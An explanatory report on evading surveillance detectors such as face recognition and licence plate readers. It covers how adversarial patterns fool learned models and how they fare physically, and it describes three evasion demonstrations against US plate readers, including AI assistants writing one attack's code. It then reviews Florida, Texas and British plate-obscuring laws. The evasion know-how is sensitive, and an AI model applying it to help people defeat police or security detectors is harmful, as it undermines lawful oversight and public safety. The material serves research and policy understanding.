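# Evasion of surveillance and detection systems in use, and how vendors, agencies and lawmakers respond

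## How automated detectors work and what it means to evade one

An automated detector flags, reads or matches something in sensor data. Police use them to read the number plates of passing cars and to compare faces with a list of wanted people. Some schools use them to screen pupils for weapons. Border agencies match travellers to passport photographs, websites estimate a visitor's age from a face, and online platforms compare uploaded pictures with files of known child abuse images. British police and other law enforcement agencies run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software they use.

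Evading a detector means deliberately causing it to miss or misread its target. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first demonstrations of evasion against spam filters to 2004, and an effective general method against neural networks, the layered models behind today's image recognition, to 2013. Some people evade detectors to hide a weapon or a stolen car, some to claim benefits in another person's name, and some because they object to the camera. *SoK*, a survey by Wenger, Shan and colleagues, reports more than a dozen new proposals in a single year for tools to stop companies or governments from recognising people's faces.

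### From sensor to human decision

Most detectors work in roughly the same way. A sensor, often a camera, makes a recording. Software prepares it, for instance by cropping the image to the face or licence plate. A model, which its developers have usually trained on many labelled examples, turns the result into a number called a score. The system raises an alert if the score is above a set value, called the detection threshold. A person then normally responds to the alert, such as an officer who stops the car, a guard who opens the bag or a moderator who looks at the picture.

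The central part of a face recognition system is a feature extractor, a neural network that converts a face into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Training pushes vectors from the same person close together and vectors from different people apart. A reference database holds the vectors of people whose names the operator already has. When a new face arrives, the system computes its vector, measures the distance to the stored ones, and reports a match if the nearest is close enough. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes two settings that generally govern such a search: how many candidates it returns, and how similar two faces must be before a candidate makes the list.

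Evasion can happen at almost any stage. Someone can stay out of the camera's view or cover up. If the software that crops faces fails to find one, there is nothing to compare. A false or doctored photograph in the reference database spoils every later comparison with it. At the matching step, a change in appearance can move a person's vector away from the stored one or towards somebody else's. Someone can also plant misleading pictures in the training data, but NIST calls this poisoning and distinguishes it from evasion, which happens after training. Wenger and colleagues note that most of the tools they surveyed are built on the assumption that the operator is scanning crowds and has no special interest in the person using the tool. An investigator looking for a particular person can use other search methods.

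Human review can correct a wrong result or fail to use a right one. The Home Office describes two checks for searches of British custody photographs. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, and an investigating officer then reviews the match and looks for other evidence, because a match counts as intelligence, not proof. Practice seems to be looser. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), relaying the Guardian's account of a police inspectorate report, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators did not know this. The evidence is second-hand, but it points to a weakness in any design that relies on a person to catch errors at the end, because that person may not know it is their job.

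### What counts as evasion

When a license plate camera fails to read a plate in heavy rain, the miss is ordinary because nobody set out to cause it. Deliberate obstruction can be as simple as pulling a scarf over the nose in front of a shop camera. Someone wearing the same scarf against the cold is just as hard to identify, and the only difference is the wearer's purpose, which no camera records. Lawmakers soon face this problem because they have to decide whether to ban the covering itself or only wearing it to avoid identification.

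An adversarial pattern is a design computed to make a machine-learning model err. The stock example is a shirt whose print causes software to overlook the wearer, though people nearby still see them. In a presentation attack, someone shows something false to a biometric sensor (one that identifies people by their bodies), as when an employee holds a colleague's photograph up to the office face scanner. Impersonation means causing the detector to report a chosen wrong identity. For example, a driver might copy the plate of another car of the same model, so that the parking fine goes to that car's owner. These categories overlap, since the employee with the photograph is using a presentation attack to impersonate a colleague.

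Avoiding recognition is generally easier than being recognised as a particular person, because any wrong answer will do. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) tested both with printed spectacle frames. Three wearers each avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonation was far less consistent. One wearer passed as the chosen target in 88% of attempts and another in only 16%. The researchers knew the inner workings of the networks they attacked, and the two networks they built for the live tests recognised only ten and 143 people. The study therefore showed that the attack could work with a real object on a real face, but it gives little evidence of how the frames would perform against a police system with millions of faces.

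Most people who try to cheat a detector do not use computed patterns. NIST reports that ID.me, a company that verified identities for American state benefit agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed pictures and videos of others. The count includes only attempts that the company noticed, so it does not show how many got through. In a later case, prosecutors said a man used wigs and fake driving licences in a $2.5 million benefit fraud. NIST also describes a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers picked out 100 evasive pages from 4,600 that the software had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made simple edits to images, without optimisation.

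### Why computed patterns fool learned models

Computed patterns that fool detectors reveal something about what the models rely on that masks and wigs do not. Developers give a detector labelled pictures rather than a description of a face or a rifle, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights until its answers fit the labels. The model ends up relying on whatever in the pictures improved the fit, which may not be anything a person would look at. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the models' vulnerability to these patterns to "non-robust features", which are regularities that predict the right answer very well in ordinary data but are brittle and mean nothing to a human viewer.

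Changes too small to notice can add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel shifts by one unit up or down at random, as camera noise might cause, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 1, which is 0.01 times the square root of 10,000. If the direction of each shift instead matches the sign of its weight, the score moves by 100, even though no pixel moves further than before. Real networks are far more complicated than one sum, but they consist of many such sums in layers, and one early explanation of the effect, recounted by Sharif and colleagues, rests on this accumulation. It also suggests that ordinary testing can miss the problem because the changes caused by rain and dirt almost never line up with the weights.

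Researchers have not agreed on the deeper cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that it is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. The interference normally stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together so that their small effects on a target feature add up. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition led to more vulnerability, and that training a network on attacks reduced superposition. With a real image classifier, they could test only whether training on attacks reduced superposition, which they had to measure indirectly.

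*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues more modestly that such sharing is sufficient but not necessary to make a model vulnerable. It also uses the idea to explain why a pattern computed for one model sometimes fools another. A later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), objects that other factors might account for the indirect measure, so the explanation remains unsettled for models of realistic size.

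For an agency buying a detector, the poor record of defences matters more than the lack of a settled theory. According to NIST, researchers have broken most of the proposed defences, and a single team got around 13 of them. Adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled attacks to the training data, has held up better, but it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, which are nearly all that a working detector receives.

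### From the laboratory to the street

What a test proves depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data. NIST recommends such tests for assessing a system's worst-case performance. In a black-box test, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A driver passing a commercial plate reader usually can't even see the output.

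Tests on digital images give the attacker another advantage: control over every pixel. Outdoors, a person controls only an object or a garment, while the light, distance, angle and camera also affect the image. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much less effective computed patterns became when printed. They tested the patterns on five objects, including a car, a cup and a stop sign, and recorded how confident two standard detectors were that the object was there. Confidence averaged 0.97 without a pattern, 0.66 with a pattern inserted digitally, and 0.90 with the same patterns printed on an industrial machine, stuck to the objects and photographed from half a metre away. Printing changed more than 99% of the pixels. Even with nothing moving, 78% of pixels differed between photographs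 taken 30 seconds apart. Biton and colleagues were making the case for another technique, which did better under specific conditions, so the weakness of printed stickers does not show that every physical attack is weak.

Coloured light is particularly difficult to reproduce in digital tests. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) varied the conditions in an indoor scene containing a printed pattern, then imitated each variation on a computer. Rotation had similar effects in the room and in the imitation, but coloured light did not. Under one lamp, the detector's average precision, a combined measure of how many objects it finds and how often it is right, was 0.40 in the room and 0.14 in the closest digital imitation. The digital result alone would have made the attack seem much stronger than it was.

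Distance weakens printed patterns too. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 of them and found that the detector's average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports considerable success with printed patterns against software that detects people, but the best results came at 1 to 1.5 metres, and few street cameras are that close to the people they film. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), which tested patches on vehicles photographed from above, also found that the placement that worked best on digital images was generally not the best in physical trials.

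For these reasons, a police force or a school can learn very little from a single success rate. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes reporting a pattern's "operational envelope" instead, which is the range of distances, angles and other conditions in which it works. Yuan and Zhang rebuilt real scenes as three-dimensional computer models and checked the method against photographs from seven locations. They found that a pattern's success from the attacker's chosen viewpoint often fell sharply outside a narrow envelope. The common shortcut, pasting a flat pattern into a picture, could predict high success at close, slanting angles where the physical pattern almost never worked.

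A detector is also only one component of a surveillance system. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) points out that many systems follow a person across frames, and some combine ordinary and thermal cameras. Disappearing from one frame may therefore achieve nothing. Suppose a pattern hides its wearer in 90% of frames and the system has 20 independent chances to detect them. The probability that the wearer stays hidden throughout is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Successive video frames are not fully independent, so the true figure would usually be higher, but the per-frame rate still overstates the wearer's chance of staying hidden.

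The most direct comparison of academic attacks with commercial products comes from cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published methods for hiding road signs on four recent car models, without knowledge of the software inside. Of 30 combinations of method, sign and car, 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers transferred their attacks between academic models. This may be partly because three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past its location, even if they had detected it for only a second, so an attack had to succeed at every moment of the approach.

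The two remaining combinations worked in all three runs, on the same car, with methods that had transferred less than half the time in the original studies. A low average success rate therefore does not mean that a particular model is safe. Surveillance products differ from driver aids in many ways, so these figures do not apply to them, but they also need to be tested directly. For this reason, it matters whether researchers who attack an American plate reader, for example, had the deployed device or a stand-in.

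### The threshold, and people who adapt to it

Even when nobody is trying to evade it, a detector misses some real threats and flags some harmless people, and adjusting its threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. In a hypothetical example, a venue screens 10,000 people, 10 of whom carry a weapon. At the vendor's recommended setting, the detector finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 500 of the other 9,990. The vendor can truthfully advertise an 80% detection rate. The false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless people flagged, is about 5%. Staff who search everyone flagged will search about 64 people for each weapon they find.

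Suppose the venue is worried about the two missed weapons and lowers the threshold. The detector now finds 9 weapons and wrongly flags 2,000 people. Finding one more weapon means searching 1,500 more unarmed people.

| Setting | Weapons found, of 10 | Harmless people flagged | Searches per weapon found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended threshold | 8 | 500 | about 64 |
| Lower threshold | 9 | 2,000 | about 223 |
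| Recommended threshold, after carriers adapt | 4 | 500 | 126 |

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs raised the match threshold for face searches in 2024, after a test found more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that produced any possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. Both percentages include wrong matches, so it is unclear how many real suspects the higher threshold missed. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* warns forces against seeking so many correct recognitions that they get more false alerts than officers can handle.

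Some detectors have much lower false alert rates than the invented 5%. London's Metropolitan Police gave a rate of 0.0003%, or around ten people, for more than three million faces scanned in the street, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Rates like this depend on the task as well as the software, partly because a larger watchlist contains more faces that a passer-by can be mistaken for. In an earlier laboratory test of police software, reported by Computer Weekly, there was one false match per 60,000 people with a watchlist of 1,000 faces and one per 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. A false alert rate also doesn't count the wanted people who walked past unrecognised.

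Back at the venue, the people who carry weapons now learn something about the detector and change what they do. At the recommended setting, its detection rate falls from the advertised 80% to 40%, so six of the 10 weapons get inside instead of two. The 500 false alarms remain, because the people who set them off had no reason to change anything. The vendor's figure was accurate for what Sharif and colleagues call "zero-effort attackers", people who make no attempt to fool the system. Standard tests of face recognition have traditionally assumed only this kind of attacker. Performance against people who do try to fool the system is called adversarial robustness, and it has to be measured separately.

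The venue would have trouble noticing that carriers had adapted. Staff handled 508 alerts per 10,000 visitors before the change and 504 after it, a difference too small to stand out from the normal variation between evenings. Unless a weapon turns up inside or testers actively try to get past the machine, it will seem to work as well as before.

### What institutions can do about it

Once evasion is discovered, the vendor can retrain or replace the detector, and the agency using it can change the threshold. The Home Office bought a new face-search algorithm after its 2025 test, though the problem there was bias rather than evasion. Retraining works best against tricks the vendor already has examples of. A lower threshold may recover some of the lost detections, but it also causes more false alarms for everyone else.

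An agency can also change the procedure around the detector by adding a second check, posting a member of staff at the scanner, or controlling more tightly where reference photographs come from. This often costs less than other remedies, but it fails when staff do not follow the procedure. Legislators can punish evasion, for example by making it an offence to obscure a number plate. That deters some people but does not improve the detector, and the police still have to catch offenders by other means. A regulator can restrict what the vendor claims, as the US consumer regulator did with a maker of weapons scanners for schools. This gives buyers a better idea of what they are paying for but does not change how the machine performs.

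The agency may withdraw the system, though cost, privacy concerns or repeated false alarms can lead to withdrawal without any attempt at evasion. Vendors, agencies and lawmakers may instead do nothing. This is sometimes sensible, since an attack that needed the model's source files and a camera half a metre away may not justify replacing a thousand cameras. Inaction is also the default when nobody has tested the detector against people who are trying to evade it.

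## Adversarial patterns tested on American licence plate readers

Since 2025, two individuals and a university team have publicly demonstrated patterns that interfere with automated licence plate readers (ALPRs). Benn Jordan, a YouTuber, put a clear printed overlay on the plate itself. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity researcher, covered a whole car with a pattern. Nikhil Kalidasu and Sahana Ganapathy, of the University of Texas at Austin, placed a printed border around the plate and ran the only controlled study. Their evidence is the strongest, but they tested the border on one car against an open-source reader. Only Swearingen tested a pattern on the make of camera that thousands of American police forces use, and he has published very little about the test.

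That camera is made by Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology, according to *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026). DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras, counts more than 130,000 AI-powered plate readers of all makes on American streets.

### From passing car to searchable record

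A Flock camera takes a burst of six to 12 photographs of each passing vehicle, according to CCJ's *Flock camera surveillance expands from crime fighting to trucking enforcement*. Software has to detect the vehicle, find the plate and read the characters. Jordan says in his video (transcript on Coconote) that such systems typically save a reading only if their confidence in it passes a threshold, such as 90%. The system stores the plate number with a time and place, and alerts the police if the number is on their "hot list" of wanted vehicles.

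Flock also stores a description of the vehicle's appearance, which the company calls a "Vehicle Fingerprint" in a 2024 presentation quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*. Officers without a full plate number can search for decals, bumper stickers or roof racks. A pattern that only prevents the software from reading the plate still leaves a searchable record of the car, and an odd-looking sticker might make that record easier to find. To stay out of the database, a driver would have to stop the software from recognising the car as a vehicle.

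### A controlled test on an open-source reader

In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) ran a white-box attack on fast-alpr, a free plate reader, with full access to its code and trained weights. They designed their patterns for a single car, plate and reader. The printed border left the plate uncovered, and they argue that this arrangement is legal in Texas. One version was meant to cause any misreading, and the other to make the reader return a particular false number.

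The researchers photographed the car with each version and with no pattern. On the ground they used a phone, from 5 to 50 feet away (about 1.5 to 15 metres) and up to 20 feet to either side, in full sun, at dusk, at night under dim street lights, and at night with a camera flash. They also took drone pictures in full sun, from up to 10 metres away and at heights between 0.5 and 3.5 metres. The software often failed to find a distant plate even without a pattern, so they needed the photographs without one to avoid counting ordinary misses as successes for the attack.

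| Condition | Change in correct reads (version meant to cause any misreading) | Chosen false plate returned (version meant to impersonate) |
|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | −49.2% | 13.8% |
| Most favourable light | −60.0% (full sun) | 17.8% (dusk) |
| Night with flash | +35% | Largely failed |
| Pattern added to photographs digitally | −72.5% | 15.9% |

The changes in correct reads are relative, so if the reader normally got 80 plates in 100 right, a fall of 49.2% would leave about 41. In the impersonation tests, the false number differed from the real one in only two characters. Getting the reader to return an unrelated plate number would presumably be harder.

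The Texas study found far lower success rates than earlier academic work, but its test was much more realistic. Kalidasu and Ganapathy list digital success rates of 85% to 97% for causing misreadings in the earlier attacks. Several of those attacks required changing the image after the camera had taken it, which a driver can't do, and one team's physical evidence was a single photograph taken in ideal conditions.

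The border worked about equally well from different angles, unlike many of the printed patterns in the previous section. Distance mattered more, but the reader's accuracy already depended heavily on distance, even on plates without the border.

Licence plates reflect light back towards its source, so when the camera used a flash, the plate stood out brightly against a dark background. In these images, the pattern meant to cause misreadings made the reader more accurate, probably because the border helped the software locate the plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think a modified border could overcome this, but they did not test one.

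This failure matters because some police cameras use a flash at night. Jordan took apart a Motorola reader made for police cars and found a separate night-time sensor surrounded by infrared lights. Its exposures are so short that little shows up except light reflected from the plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not test infrared cameras, but of their four lighting conditions, the one in which the attack failed is the closest to how this camera works after dark.

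They also scored each photograph separately, whereas a Flock camera takes several of each car. If a reader had a 41% chance of reading the plate in each photograph, and the photographs were independent, it would read at least one of six correctly about 96% of the time. Photographs of the same car are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, and the system would still have to choose between conflicting readings. Even so, if the success rate per photograph halved, the police may miss far fewer than half of the passing cars.

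A driver would also know much less about the reader than Kalidasu and Ganapathy did. They designed the pattern for the smaller of two sizes of the same plate-finding model, then measured its effect on both. The smaller model's confidence that it had found a plate fell by 20.5% on average, and the larger model's by 14.2%. If the effect weakens between two such similar models, it could easily disappear on a commercial reader built differently. Kalidasu and Ganapathy do not claim that their patterns would work on another car, plate or system. They chose not to test commercial readers, to avoid enabling real harm, and have not released their software.

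The attack cost less than $100, excluding the evaluation, and about half of that went on printing. AI coding assistants, ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote all the code and suggested the two techniques that the paper presents as its main innovations. Both models are now well behind the best available, so neither money nor programming skill is likely to be much of an obstacle, though getting a commercial reader's weights still might be. The study did not compare beginners working with and without an assistant, so it does not measure how much the assistants would help them.

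### A clear overlay on the plate

Jordan's demonstration is harder to assess because he gave no success rate. He tested four readers, including software from Rekor, a competitor of Flock's, but no Flock camera. His lawyer had warned him that showing any Flock hardware could jeopardise the video, and had also raised concerns about switching on the Motorola reader. Jordan instead built his own reader around a camera with the same specifications as the Motorola's daytime sensor. His results therefore cover commercial and open-source software on home-made equipment in daylight.

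Hackaday reported that some patterns made the software return a wrong number and others kept it from finding the plate. In the video, a reader correctly reads Jordan's custom plate without an overlay and registers nothing once he adds one. He says "not all of them passed the test" but "a lot of them did", and does not give a success rate or the number of runs.

He drove past at about 12 miles per hour and at parking-lot speeds, which he admits was easy for the cameras. The slow speed may have made the reader harder to fool by giving it a sharper picture, but motion at road speed might blur the pattern as well as the plate. He had also picked out patterns with software whose output he could see, while a driver passing a police camera cannot see what it reads.

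Jordan aimed to make the patterns invisible, but the prototypes he filmed had visible specks, which he joked about passing off as mud. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* nonetheless describes the patterns as invisible. Jordan told viewers not to put them on their cars, and Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) warned that drivers in Florida could go to jail for doing so. Unlike the Texas team, Jordan published his code, so others could check his results, though no independent replication seems to have appeared.

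### A wrapped car and a Flock camera

In August 2026 Swearingen and the YouTube car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the car was visible to the camera, but the software did not classify it as a car.

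If that is right, an officer searching the database might find no trace of the Yaris, even though anyone watching the footage would notice it immediately. The system looks for a plate, a make and a colour only once it has recognised a vehicle. If it doesn't recognise one, it would not create the "Vehicle Fingerprint" that is supposed to help when a plate is unreadable, and a wanted car would not set off an alert.

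But investigators might have no images of the car to review. Swearingen has said that the camera saves a photograph only if it detects a car with at least 75% confidence. 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says Its ALPRs Don't Do Video* quotes an earlier company blog post promising that an optional update would soon let all existing Flock plate readers stream live video and record clips. Police who used this feature could still find the car by eye if they knew roughly when to look.

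The result looked weaker in Donut Media's own video. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reported in September that the camera in the video was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car with the body wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows. The August reports did not mention this, and it is unclear whether the car at Def Con had its windows covered.

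Covering the windows also makes the result harder to interpret. It added more of the pattern but also hid the glass, and a car without visible windows looks less like a car whatever is printed on it. The computed pattern may therefore explain only part of the result. Testing the same Yaris with its body and windows covered in plain vinyl would help separate the two effects, but nobody has reported doing so.

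Even a clean success at Def Con would have shown only that the wrap can work, since a wrap that fools the camera just 20% of the time could still pass a single test. To show with 95% confidence that it works at least 86% of the time, Swearingen would need about 20 successes in a row. If those all came from one camera on one afternoon, the result might not apply to other cameras or conditions. The accounts of the test do not give the number of passes, the speed, the distance or the camera's settings.

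Swearingen says he has run about 31 million tests and that his patterns have defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. TechSpot reports that these include software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon's police body cameras and Clearview AI's face recognition. A manufacturer may have retrained the software or combined it with other checks, so these results do not establish the conclusion in Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* that the patterns can fool the products themselves. The road-sign attacks in the previous section lost most of their effect on commercial cars.

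Jalopnik also notes that Swearingen has published few technical details. That is understandable for someone who wants his patterns to keep working, but it prevents others from checking his claim. He has a financial interest in the claim because he is raising money for the project on Kickstarter, where he shows a patterned T-shirt.

### What Flock has said and changed

Flock does not appear to have responded publicly to any of the three demonstrations. The reports in Carscoops, Jalopnik, Hackaday and The Decoder quote no reply from any other manufacturer. No one seems to have independently tested patterns of this kind on a deployed American plate reader.

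The changes Flock announced in the week after Def Con concerned privacy. It made a tool for detecting misuse by officers mandatory and cut its default storage period from 30 days to one week in some places, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). The company attributed the changes to a year of listening to customers, communities and civil liberties groups. The cities that have since dropped its cameras did so for reasons other than evasion.

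Flock Safety's marketing does address more ordinary ways of hiding a plate. *Not all license plate readers are equal* says that the company's system can read paper, temporary and covered plates, and that vehicle identification "fills the gap" when it cannot. This would be a reasonable answer to Jordan's overlay or the Texas border, which both leave the rest of the car recognisable, but it does not help if the software fails to recognise the car.

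Flock Safety's *Vehicle recognition software for investigation grade LPR* advises buyers to test any system they are considering with partial, temporary, covered, swapped and missing plates. This is good advice, and more than many detector vendors offer, but the list does not include computed patterns.

According to Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, Flock blamed the police after its cameras, which were looking for the plate 34 DTM, flagged a car with the plate 34 10 DTM. The company maintained that the system had worked correctly, and a representative explained that the software had searched for those characters and found them. This was an ordinary error, but if Flock took the same view of a deliberate impersonation, the officer would have to notice that the car was the wrong one.

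### Proposed defences

An officer can often catch a misread plate by comparing the alert with the photograph. Flock's guide for buyers recommends checking the plate, state, image and vehicle attributes against one another before acting on an alert. If a reader returns the number of a stolen white van and the photograph shows a red saloon, the mistake is easy to spot. The check is less useful if the attacker has chosen the plate of a similar car, and it doesn't help against a pattern that makes the plate unreadable, because there is no alert to check.

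Officers already receive many wrong alerts. Anderson cites a 2024 analysis by a Californian police department, which found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent. Jalopnik, apparently referring to the same analysis, writes that the cameras read only 29% of plates correctly, but the figure is a share of alerts, not of all plates read. For example, software that reads 99% of a million plates correctly still misreads 10,000. If 71 of those misreadings happen to match a wanted plate, and 29 wanted cars are read correctly, then 71 out of 100 alerts are wrong. An occasional deliberate impersonation would be hard to pick out among so many misreadings.

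Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest several technical defences. The simplest is to compress each image and then sharpen it before reading it, which can remove the fine detail that some patterns depend on. Jordan had already argued that this would work badly for plate readers, because they need fine detail to tell characters apart. It would also add processing time and cost. Jordan has a stake in the matter, but his objection is plausible. Neither he nor the Texas team has measured how much accuracy plate readers would lose.

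Another proposal is to limit how strongly any one feature in the image can activate the network. Many adversarial patches work by producing activations much stronger than those from the real plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy expect a cap to stop simple attacks like theirs, but they did not test one. Attackers who knew about the cap could look for patterns that stay below it.

The system could also look for the patterns themselves, since most of them, including the Texas border, look strange to a person, but so do many decorative plate frames and bumper stickers. American plate readers record billions of plates a month. A filter that wrongly flagged one car in 1,000 would produce a million false alarms per billion plates, far more than anyone could review. A police force could reduce that number by reviewing only flagged cars whose plates the software could not read, but it would then miss impersonations.

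Patterns that resemble dirt may be the hardest to deal with, because neither software nor a police officer can easily tell whether a driver put the marks there on purpose. Kalidasu and Ganapathy recommend including attacks in the training data to counter these patterns, but this usually makes the software less accurate on ordinary images, and the police could lose more readings that way than to the attacks.

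Whether any of this is worth doing depends on how well the patterns work on cameras in use, which a police force could test without much difficulty. It could drive a car past one of its own cameras a few dozen times, with and without a pattern, by day and by night, and look up what the system recorded. According to Jordan, Flock's contracts forbid customers to take its cameras apart or reverse-engineer them, but this test would require neither.

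## Laws against hiding number plates in Florida, Texas and Britain

Most people who hide a number plate from a camera use a tinted cover, a film or another car's number, and lawmakers wrote their rules mainly to stop these methods. Whether the rules also cover the printed patterns that Jordan, Swearingen and the Texas researchers tested depends on a few words in each statute. Florida's wording very probably covers a pattern laid over the plate. It is less clear whether Florida's or Texas's law covers a border printed around the plate. No court in either state or in Britain appears to have ruled on a pattern of this kind.

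### What Florida's House Bill 253 forbids

State representative Doug Bankson, who sponsored Florida's House Bill 253, wanted to penalise products that hide a plate from speed cameras and toll systems, according to Winter Garden Vox's *Bankson "tag flipping" bill heads to House floor vote*. The House passed the bill 115 to 0, and it took effect on 1 October 2025 as chapter 2025-36 of the state's laws.

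Under the Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025), section 320.061 prohibits putting on or around a plate any coating, covering "or other material" that interferes with the "legibility, angular visibility, or detectability" of any feature of the plate, or with the ability to record one. The bill also adds section 320.262, which covers "license plate obscuring devices". These are manual, electronic or mechanical devices designed to be installed on a vehicle to switch plates, flip the plate out of sight, obscure its main features or interfere with recording them. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2025) gives the maximum penalties.

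| Conduct | Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly altering or obscuring a plate | Second-degree misdemeanour | 60 days in jail, $500 fine |
| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | Second-degree misdemeanour | 60 days in jail, $500 fine |
| Making, selling or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanour | One year in jail, $1,000 fine |
| Using one to help commit a crime, or to avoid detection or arrest for it | Third-degree felony | Five years in prison, $5,000 fine |

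Obscuring a plate had previously carried a base fine of $60. The new penalty was a return to an old one, as the lawyer Marsey (2025) explained to the state's police chiefs in *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes*, since the offence had been a crime until legislators reduced it to a traffic infraction in October 2010. Apart from the penalty, the wording of section 320.061 hardly changed in 2025, so its references to detectability and recording are older than the recent demonstrations. The state's highway patrol had already warned drivers that airbrushed and vinyl-wrapped plates broke this section, in FLHSMV's *Florida Highway Patrol Warns Public of Strict Enforcement* (2024). The ban on devices, which covers merely owning one, is new.

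### Patterns that people can read and cameras cannot

Carscoops argued in December 2025 that Florida's law covers Jordan's overlay, because the statute isn't limited to what people can read. This is probably right for section 320.061. The overlay covers the plate, it is meant to make the plate harder to detect, and the section doesn't require that the detection be done by a human. The overlay would also prevent the plate from being recorded if the system discards pictures in which it finds no plate. If the system keeps them, a driver could argue that the camera did record the plate, since anyone can read it in the photograph, and that only the software failed. But that argument would answer only the part of the section about recording.

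The ban on devices is harder to apply. A motorised plate flipper is clearly a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device", but a transparent sticker may not be. If a sticker counts, keeping one in a drawer is a crime, and printing one for a friend is a more serious one. The section has no exception for research, but it refers only to devices, so publishing code, as Jordan did, is probably outside it.

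Neither section clearly covers Swearingen's car wrap. Section 320.061 applies to material "onto or around" a plate, which does not naturally describe a pattern on the doors and windows. The ban on devices has no such limit, but it requires that the device's purpose be to interfere with the plate. If Swearingen's pattern works, it does so by stopping the software from recognising the car, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that preventing the plate from being read was also part of its purpose.

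### The trouble with frames

The 2025 law caused trouble for drivers with ordinary plate frames. Section 320.061 protected "any feature or detail", and a dealer's frame often covers part of the slogan "Sunshine State". In *Obscured License Plates*, Kerner (2025), the head of the state's motor vehicle department, told all police agencies on 12 December that a frame was lawful if it left the plate number and registration sticker visible and an officer could still tell which state had issued the plate. However, Kerner was interpreting the ban on devices, which protects only "primary features", and the guidance did not change the broader wording of section 320.061.

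Two days after the date on that memo, police in Davie arrested a man over an obscured plate. The frame had covered the first "S" of "Sunshine State", according to Osprey Observer's *Florida Clarifies License Plate Frame Law After Confusion* (2026). The officer's affidavit referred instead to dark tints, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *South Florida police department apologizes to man for 'invalid' arrest*. The department apologised and called the arrest invalid. The arrest may have been unlawful even if the plate had been unreadable. Marsey cites a 2012 appeal ruling, under the earlier criminal version of the section, that officers could not arrest a driver for a tinted plate cover because they had not seen him fit it, and should have issued a citation instead.

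In Local 10's *Confusion over new Florida license plate law leads to mistaken arrest* (2025), Tamara Lave, a law professor at the University of Miami, complained that the law "allows the police to stop just about anybody". A driver similarly argued in a federal lawsuit filed in March 2026 that section 320.061 was unconstitutionally vague. The driver's lawyers, Ticket Toro (2026), asked the court in May to suspend enforcement against frames that left the number and sticker visible. The legislature had already passed an amendment granting most of what the motion requested, but it would not take effect until October, and the lawyers wanted to stop arrests in the meantime. No ruling seems to have followed.

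The amendment in the Florida Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 488* (2026) took effect on 1 October 2026. Section 320.061 now protects only the plate number and the registration sticker. A frame or "decorative border" is lawful if it does not "obscure the visibility" of either. Bankson (2026), in *Legislature fixes license plate obscuring law*, presented the change as helping people with college and sports-team frames.

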